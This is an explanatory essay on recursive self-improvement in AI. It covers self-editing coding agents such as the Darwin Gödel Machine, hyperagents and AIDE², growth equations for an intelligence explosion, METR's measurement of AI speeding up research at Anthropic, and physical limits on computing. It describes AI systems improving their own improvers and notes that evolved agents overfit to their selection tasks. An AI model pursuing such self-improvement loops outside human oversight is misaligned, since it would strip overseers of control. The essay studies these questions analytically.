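Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at coding is also better at editing itself, since self-editing is a coding task. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tests this with data from the DGM's run. Children of better parents improved less, by about 1.5 points for every 10 points of parental score, though the data are also consistent with no relationship. The average change in score from an edit fell by 2.1 points every 10 generations.

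The agents got better at editing their own code without breaking it. On SWE-bench, 43% of self-edits produced a working agent in the first half of the run, and 55% in the second half. When the starting agent made every edit, its success rate fell from 42% to 23% as the code it was editing became less like its own.

The DGM's improver therefore improved only by wasting fewer attempts. This let it try more working agents in 80 iterations, but each edit brought no larger gain. The advantage is also limited, because the share of edits that work cannot double from 55%.

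### The successors of 2026

One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), chooses parents by how well their descendants perform instead of by their own scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps this method but changes what the agent sees before it edits itself. The system, MGM, can show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also show the agent how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task.

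Both systems used a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and were limited to 24 self-edits and 200 task attempts. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench, the HGM's score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% and the MGM's rose to 78.3%. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the HGM's score rose from 50.8% to 77.9% and the MGM's rose to 93.2%. The MGM's runs took 96 hours for SWE-bench and 40 hours for Polyglot on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

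The MGM's gains carried over to a second benchmark. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot also improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, while the HGM's agent fell to 13.3%. These tests show that the MGM produced an agent that is better at programming, but they don't measure whether it is also better at editing agents.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* whether the loop needs task scores. In each generation, their system, ELITE, applies up to seven different changes to copies of the same parent. A language model then reads the resulting code and combines the changes that seem to work well together. The only automatic checks are whether the new agent runs and still has the functions it needs.

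Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, using the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM selected agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. None of the runs used the other two benchmarks.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
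| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 | $8 |

The DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks they used for selection and almost nothing elsewhere. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, both gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the HGM also gained 8 on Polyglot. An agent's rising score can therefore reflect better programming, a closer fit to one set of tasks, or both.

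ELITE's gains shrank quickly in the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely. The first accepted update raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added a net 5 points, and two of them lowered the score. Five of the ten generations produced no update.

In a run with a different scaffold and Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came later than the first accepted update. The agent initially solved 43 of the 60 tasks. The first accepted update added one solved task, the next two added four between them, and the last three added two. With so few tasks and some randomness in every attempt, it is hard to tell a real trend from luck.

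### Improving the improver

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) defines the improver as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent could not change much of this mechanism. It could rewrite the code it used to make edits, but not the step that suggested what to change or the rule for choosing parent agents.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made more of the improver editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. They first let hyperagents evolve on two tasks: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and writing reward functions for training simulated robots. The hyperagents developed ways to record their past scores and save notes for later generations, such as a warning that the last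 change had overcorrected.

The next experiment tested the improver separately from the agent it improves. Zhang and colleagues froze a meta agent, gave it 50 attempts to build a better grader of Olympiad mathematics solutions, and measured the gain in accuracy on new problems. The medians from five runs were:

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
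| Original | Evolved | 0.10 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, which had never worked on mathematics grading. This is the clearest evidence so far that such a loop can produce a better improver. But the starting graders scored zero because they didn't give their answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format.

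The advantage also did not clearly compound. In a longer experiment, the hyperagents could keep rewriting their own meta agents for 200 iterations. Those that started with the evolved version reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even when frozen, the evolved meta agent had already reached 0.63 in 50 attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement."

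Evidence from scientific research tasks is weaker still. *RecurSciBench* (2026) compares four self-improving systems, including hyperagents, before and after they evolve. On 20 held-out tasks, overall changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half were negative. Hyperagents improved in two of six cases.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether an improved agent could take over the improvement loop. The system, AIDE², improves an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and writing optimization algorithms. Every version had the same budget for each task, so higher scores could not come from spending more on computing.

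In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years. On four other benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the human-designed one.

Two of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first six proposals, and the other five took another 79, so improvements did not become easier to find. But that run could hardly have shown a better agent finding improvements faster, because the human-designed agent, not the evolving one, proposed every rewrite.

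Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test to compare the evolved agent from step 47 with the human-designed agent. Each drove the improvement loop in three runs of 50 steps, beginning with the same starting agent. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. Runs driven by the evolved agent reached roughly their final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the others. This could mean that the evolved agent makes improvements faster, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

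Choosing the agent with the highest score may also be the wrong way to find a good improver. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best current agent is not necessarily the best at producing stronger descendants.

### Frozen models and scores that stop at 100%

In all these experiments, the language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stayed fixed, so the loops could improve how an agent used its model but not the model itself. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a future DGM could retrain its own model, but they left this out because training is so expensive.

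New models have made a larger difference than self-editing did in the DGM's original run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the DGM's starting agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks, and 80 iterations raised this to 50%. Ren and colleagues used the same starting scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and that agent solved 64% of a different sample before making any edits. The cost of a DGM run has also fallen from $22,000 to $45, mostly because of cheaper models and smaller tests rather than self-editing.

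A benchmark score also cannot show unbounded gains, because it cannot exceed 100%. The MGM reached 93.2% on Polyglot, so even a perfect successor could raise that score by only about 7%.

Measuring the failure rate instead doesn't solve the problem. The MGM cut its failure rate from 49.2% to 6.8%, about a sevenfold reduction, and in principle the rate can keep falling by the same factor forever. But 6.8% of 60 tasks is about four tasks, so two more halvings would leave one unsolved. Once an agent solved that task, the benchmark couldn't distinguish slight further improvements from vast ones. The DGM's rules would also end the chain at that point, because an agent with a perfect score cannot become a parent.

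The maximum score also makes shrinking gains hard to interpret. Even if an agent's ability grew steadily, it would gain fewer points as it ran out of unsolved tasks. This plausibly explains some of ELITE's slowdown above 80%. It is a weaker explanation for the DGM, whose edits were bringing smaller gains while its best score was still 50% or less. It would be a stronger one if many of the remaining tasks were too hard for the frozen model with any scaffold.

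To show that growth continues, researchers would need a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks an agent can complete, or new tests that get harder as the agents improve. They would also need to separate the gains from agents rewriting their own code from the gains due to better models and more computing power.

### AlphaEvolve and Amdahl's law

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found the 48-multiplication method for 4-by-4 matrices, uses a similar loop to improve other programs rather than its own scaffold. *AlphaEvolve*, a forum thread that Eric started in 2025, quotes DeepMind's results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

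AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model that proposes its changes. Much of the training time goes to running kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavy operation on a chip. DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up the matrices in one of Gemini's matrix multiplication kernels, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

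The large difference between those two numbers follows from a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If one part of a job takes a fraction f of the total time, and that part becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The first term in the denominator is the time for everything else, which doesn't change.

Amdahl's law also limits how much more this kernel could speed up training. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time. If this reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 1/18.7 of that time, or roughly 5%. With an infinitely fast kernel, the other 95% would remain, and training would be only about 6% faster. These figures are approximate because DeepMind rounded the 1%.

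If AlphaEvolve could repeatedly make the same kernel 23% faster, the first round would cut 1% of the original training time, the second 0.8% and the third 0.7%. After ten rounds the kernel would run eight times as fast, but training would take only 4.7% less time than at the start. Even if the speed of one part grows exponentially, each round saves less training time than the last, and the total saving is finite.

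The limit applies only while the rest of the job stays the same. As one kernel gets faster, the other parts take up a larger share of the time, so they become better targets for optimization. If AlphaEvolve made every part of training 23% faster, training as a whole would be 23% faster. Any parts it could not speed up would limit the overall gain.

Faster training would make AlphaEvolve better at improving code only if Google used the time saved to train a stronger Gemini and that model proposed better changes. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each round of this process took months.

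## AI systems that do AI research: growth equations and measured speed

AlphaEvolve speeds up one part of the work of building its successor. If AI systems also chose research directions, ran the experiments and trained the new models, each improvement could speed up the search for the next. But improvements tend to get harder to find, which slows the search. Growth equations describe what happens when either effect outweighs the other. Since October 2026, several organizations have published measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

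### Growth below, at and above an exponent of 1

The simplest equation is

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A is an AI system's capability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast A is increasing, and k is a constant. The growth exponent p sets the strength of the feedback, since doubling A makes progress 2^p times as fast.

If p = 1, the solution is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. For any other p,

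A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt.

When p is below 1, the right-hand side increases steadily, and A eventually grows like t^(1/(1−p)), which is linear for p = 0 and quadratic for p = 1/2. When p is above 1, the last term is negative, so the right-hand side falls to zero at time 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)). Because the left-hand side is A to a negative power, A becomes infinite at that time, which is called a finite-time singularity.

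Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives:

| p | Each doubling takes | A after 10 years, starting from 1 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long as the last | 11 | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 26 | Grows as the square of time |
| 1 | The same time | 1,024 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 65,000 | Infinite after 14.9 years |
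| 1.5 | 0.71 times | | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | | Infinite after 2 years |

The bottom row shows the doublings in Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, each quicker than the last. The model was one of the earliest attempts to describe an intelligence explosion with equations.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that an equation with p close to 2 fitted two thousand years of world population data very well. They used it to calculate that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate peaked later in the 1960s and then fell, and a little over 8 billion people were alive when that date passed.

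Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that A could still rise by many orders of magnitude before such an equation stops fitting.

### A test for singularities

There is no reason why progress has to depend on a power of A. If dA/dt = f(A) for some other function f, then rising by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to reach infinity:

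t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If f is always positive, A has a singularity exactly when this integral is finite.

With f(A) = A², the integral of 1/f(A) from 1 to infinity is 1, so A starts at 1 and becomes infinite at time 1. With f(A) = A log A, the integral up to a given A grows like log(log A), which increases extremely slowly but without limit, so A never becomes infinite. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which eventually exceeds every exponential. Starting from 2, A has 6,631 digits after ten units of time.

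Ord suggests that AI researchers might learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution is proportional to log A, where A is the number of researchers. Growth would then be proportional to A log A. This is close to the borderline for a singularity, since raising log A to the power 1.01 is enough to produce one. If good ideas became even slightly harder to find, growth could fall well below A log A.

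### Why the length of the loop matters

These equations assume that every small gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, people or machines have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build another. Ord calls the time that one full pass through this improvement loop takes the generation time. His main result is that there can be no singularity if the generation time is fixed, however large the gains are, because only a finite number of passes can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

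Doubling times can keep shrinking toward zero without leading to a singularity. Suppose A starts at 1 and increases by A² once a year. Its values after each of the first five years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A doubles once in the first year and almost eleven times in the fifth, or about every 34 days on average, but it is finite at every date. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same starting value, reaches infinity after one year.

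For a singularity, two things have to be true. The generation times must have a finite sum, and A must eventually pass every number. Doing extremely well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show:

- The nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The times add up to infinity, so only about 12,000 passes fit into the first ten years. A grows incomprehensibly fast but has no singularity.
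- The nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years, so A is infinite by then.

The second chain also shows how physically unrealistic a singularity is. By year 100, A has risen by only about 516, but the chain has already completed around 10^224 passes.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same borderline when he improved on Solomonoff's model. Generation times shrink quickly enough for a singularity if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

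### What keeps the generation time up

The improvement loops in AI research vary greatly in length. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, finding a better way to pretrain a model takes months, and replacing the process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to stop producing gains if nothing else changes, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

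Training is the most obvious delay, since pretraining a leading model can occupy large data centers for several months. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Companies would have good reason to do this if progress were so fast that a model was out of date by the end of a long run. They might also avoid new pretraining altogether by improving scaffolds, fine-tuning existing models or modifying parts of them.

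Eth and Davidson write that training runs could eventually approach zero length as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last. That isn't guaranteed, since runs could keep getting shorter but level off at a week. If the nth run took 1/n years, run lengths would approach zero, but too slowly for a singularity, because the total time would still grow without limit.

A minimum generation time would make growth eventually exponential, so A would not become infinite in finite time. Suppose each pass doubles A, the first takes a year, and each takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, A becomes infinite after ten years. If no pass can take less than a month, A has doubled 33 times by the ten-year mark and keeps doubling every month, which is exponential growth of 4,096-fold a year. Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might look like this, with exponential growth at human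 speed, then a period of acceleration, then exponential growth at machine speed until A approaches some upper limit.

### Deriving the exponent from the economics of research

The growth exponent for AI research depends on how much extra researchers help and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Recent models take both from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

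Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The two exponents are:

- λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help. If λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they duplicate work or get in each other's way.
- β measures how much harder it gets to find the next improvement. If β = 1 and the number of researchers never changes, A increases by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

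With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, the exponent of A is below 1, and progress is slower than exponential. AI researchers are different because better software lets the same computers run more of them. If C is the hardware's computing power and A is the efficiency of the software, the amount of AI labor is L = C × A, a product also known as effective compute. Substituting this for L gives

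dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With fixed hardware, the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when λ > β, that is, when the extra AI researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

Estimates usually combine λ and β into one number, the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When research effort grows exponentially, r = λ/β in Jones's equation, so

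p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r).

The exponent is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. If λ = 1, the formula simplifies to p = 2 − 1/r.

Forethought illustrates slowing and accelerating progress with an example in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. It starts with one researcher, whose efficiency doubles after two papers, so the same computer can then run two. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If that pattern continued forever, the number of researchers would grow without limit within eight months.

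### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought relies mainly on studies by the research group Epoch AI. The last two columns of the table below show what each estimate would mean if AI systems did all the work on fixed hardware and λ were 1.

| Field | Returns to research | Growth exponent | Each doubling takes |
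|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long as the last |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.94 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.82 times |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 | 0.77 times |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.71 | 0.61 times |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | 1.75 | 0.59 times |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. The estimate for image recognition has a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even here the data don't settle whether progress would accelerate. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting researchers, which ignores changes in their skill. It also measured the compute needed to train a system, while the argument about running more AI researchers depends on the compute needed to use one.

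The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. The median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, and American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4.

For language models, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Its preliminary work suggested that the returns were at least as high as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate of r to account for gains these studies leave out. Better scaffolding and fine-tuning might double r, and so might improvements that give models new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for existing ones. Their best guess, which relies heavily on judgment rather than measurement, was that r is between 1 and 4.

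### Do better researchers need more computers?

In all of these studies, computing power was growing along with the number of researchers. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and larger computers let them run more and bigger tests. If larger computers drove much of the past progress, fixed hardware would slow software research no matter how many researchers there were. Eth and Davidson reduced their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason.

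That range covers every kind of growth in the first table. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.5, software would become 13 times as efficient in a year, and each doubling would take longer than the last. With r = 1, it would become 4,096 times as efficient in the same time. With r = 2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 3.4 months.

Whether progress accelerates can depend on whether the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. Suppose β is 0.7 and research speed depends equally on researchers and experiments, so that doubling both doubles it, while doubling either alone multiplies it by 1.41. If only the number of AI researchers grows with A, then p = 1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, and progress slows down. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, the number of experiments grows with A too, so p rises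 to 1.3 and progress accelerates.

The main reply to the objection that computing power limits AI research is that researchers could learn more from the computing power they have. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. Researchers can often learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work on methods such as prompting that need little computing power.

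But this doesn't reduce the computing power needed for an experiment that has to use a company's largest computer. Some algorithms may show their advantage only at a scale nobody has tried. If so, past researchers kept finding easy improvements because their computers kept growing, and those improvements could run out on fixed hardware.

Making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor, even when computing power isn't scarce. In a July note published by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), a researcher guessed that overall progress would double when each researcher became about 3.5 times as productive. If the same relationship held at every speed, λ would be about 0.55, and progress would accelerate only if β were lower than that.

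### Yudkowsky and Chollet on growth

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system which feeds its gains back into its own design should either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. This is true of dA/dt = kA^p, where only p = 1 gives exponential growth, but a minimum generation time can produce exponential growth in a much wider range of systems. This does little to weaken his practical conclusion, since growth can be far too fast for people to keep up with even without a singularity.

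*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses human evolution as evidence about the returns on improving a mind's design. Natural selection turned an ape with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's into a human within a few million years, apparently without needing ever stronger selection for each further gain. Yudkowsky concluded that returns do not fall sharply in this range. But this example comes from one line of descent, and evolution did not get better at designing brains as the brains improved. The evidence therefore bears on the difficulty of each step but not on the whole loop, in which each improved mind helps design the next.

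François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools, computers and education, which help scientists discover more. In his view, scientific progress has still been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and their funding have grown exponentially. His explanation was that as science grows, problems get harder and scientists have more trouble coordinating and keeping up with each other's work. In Jones's equation, this means a high β and a low λ. Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and an environment, so improving the brain alone soon makes something else the bottleneck.

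Whether progress looks linear depends on how people measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Yudkowsky responds to examples like science by arguing that the feedback has never reached scientists' brains, which have the same basic design as they did centuries ago. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models every few months.

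But the history of science is evidence that better tools alone need not produce runaway growth, and Jones developed his equation to explain a similar pattern in the economy. If AI systems mainly serve as better tools, while people still make the decisions that limit progress, Chollet's comparison will be a good one.

In 2019, Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by how many skills it has. By this measure, a model that scores higher because it trained on more data would not necessarily be more intelligent. A chain could therefore show rapid growth in efficiency or benchmark scores with little growth in intelligence as he defines it.

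### How fast are the models improving?

METR tracks AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's original tasks, time horizons doubled about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

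The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that require more judgment. METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Epoch AI's study, the three measures on which AI progress had sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier.

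### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this question directly. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

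Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, which uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gave 1.4. This figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate Anthropic's later acceleration.

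METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

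*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October, concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated Google DeepMind's AI research from end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Six weeks later, DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models, including Argon, between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu didn't say the self-improvement loop runs without people.

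Both statements can be true. AI could have helped much more with the later models than with Argon, or it could have been important to work that was still progressing at its old speed. More frequent releases also don't show that capabilities are growing faster, since each release could be a smaller improvement. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure that would distinguish these explanations.

### What a doubling in speed implies

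AI research can speed up once without continuing to accelerate, just as a compiler that compiles itself gets faster only once. Whether AI research keeps accelerating depends on how strong each part of the feedback loop is.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and considers what METR's results show about each:

- Better models provide more research labor. The evidence here was much stronger than Davidson had expected, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in useful labor.
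- More labor increases the total research effort. Progress roughly doubled although computing power did not start growing faster, which rules out the view that computing power already limits progress strictly. It could still become the limit later.
- More research effort produces better models. Davidson sees slightly more reason for optimism about this stage, since some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

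Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "still could go either way." Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same report, noting that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Automating all of AI research would complete the loop, but whether the loop then speeds up would still depend on λ and β.

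### Why none of this measures the growth exponent

METR's time horizons have doubled at a fairly regular pace, but a steady exponential trend can occur without feedback from AI. In Jones's equation, if the number of human researchers grows by a fixed percentage each year, A eventually grows exponentially too, whatever the value of β. AI companies have been adding staff, money and computing power throughout the period METR studied. Measuring p would require finding out how the speed of progress changes with A while everything else stays the same.

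Time horizons are also a poor choice for A. Ord compares them to the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops failing. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's test at any length without error, but it could still be slow, expensive or bad at learning, and other models could be much better.

Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration doesn't give a definite value for p either. If steady growth on the benchmark index corresponds to exponential growth in A, as with Elo, then A's percentage growth rate rose 1.9-fold between the two periods. In that case, p would be about 1.58 if A itself tripled between them, 1.28 if it rose tenfold, and 1.14 if it rose a hundredfold. Nobody knows which is closest, since the index doesn't measure how many times more capable a model has become. These values also hold only if feedback caused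 the whole acceleration. With METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 in place of 1.9, and a tenfold rise in A, p would be only 1.04.

METR's judgment tasks test a few skills that matter in research, and Google's finding is about the speed of research at one company. Neither has the data needed to separate λ from β.

Even an exact measurement of p today might not predict later growth. Ord gives the example of a measure, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, A grows like e^(0.05t²), which outpaces every exponential but has no singularity. dA/dt is then proportional to A√(log A). When A has risen by 65%, the apparent p is 2, and extrapolating from that would predict a singularity. By the time A has risen 148-fold, the apparent p has fallen to 1.1, and it continues to approach 1.

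Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would show whether generation times are falling, but a few years of data couldn't show how far they can fall.

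## Physical limits on computing speed

The growth equations for AI research set no upper limit on A, but physics limits how fast any computer can work, whatever program it runs. The main limits come from the computer's energy, the heat it gives off and the time signals take to cross it.

### Energy and operations

To carry out an operation, a computer normally has to move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured above its lowest possible energy, needs at least

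h / (4E)

seconds to do this, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A system that alternates between two states can reach this speed. One that runs through a long sequence of different states needs twice as long per step, so an extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10^33 steps per second.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer that uses all its energy for computing, including the energy in its mass. By E = mc², that energy is 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10^50, operations per second, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs proportionally slower.

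Lloyd stresses that nobody may ever reach this limit. The computer would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, much like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every 10^10 operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second.

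Energy alone does not strictly limit computing speed. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum computers that perform G operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states, however large G is. At any moment, such a computer is in a superposition of many stages of the calculation, so each operation barely changes its overall state. For a given energy, the number of operations per second therefore grows in proportion to G. But the clock in Jordan's design has one quantum bit for each step, so longer computations need more hardware. Jordan concludes that deriving a speed limit also requires other assumptions, such as limits on information density and signal speed.

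### Heat from erased bits

An AND gate takes two bits and returns one. If it returns 0, its input could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has lost information. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that each lost bit must release at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is 2.85 × 10^-21 joules, according to Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, who adds that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. One watt can therefore pay for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second.

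Cooling a computer reduces the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but the refrigerator also uses energy. At 3 kelvins, the minimum is a hundredth of what it is at 300 kelvins. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 times that energy to move the resulting heat into a room at 300 kelvins, so the total is the same as for erasing the bit at 300 kelvins.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations, which lose none, are enough for any computation. A reversible computer could in principle recover the energy it used for each step, but in practice it would make errors, and Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that correcting errors erases bits. Its energy use therefore still grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however low the error rate. *Energy-Time-Accuracy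 Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that any computation that finishes in a finite time must also use more energy than Landauer's minimum, because only a system in equilibrium at every moment could reach that minimum.

### Signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light, which moves at about 3 × 10^8 meters per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 centimeters in one of those cycles. Light takes 3.3 microseconds, or about 6,100 cycles, to cross a data center one kilometer wide.

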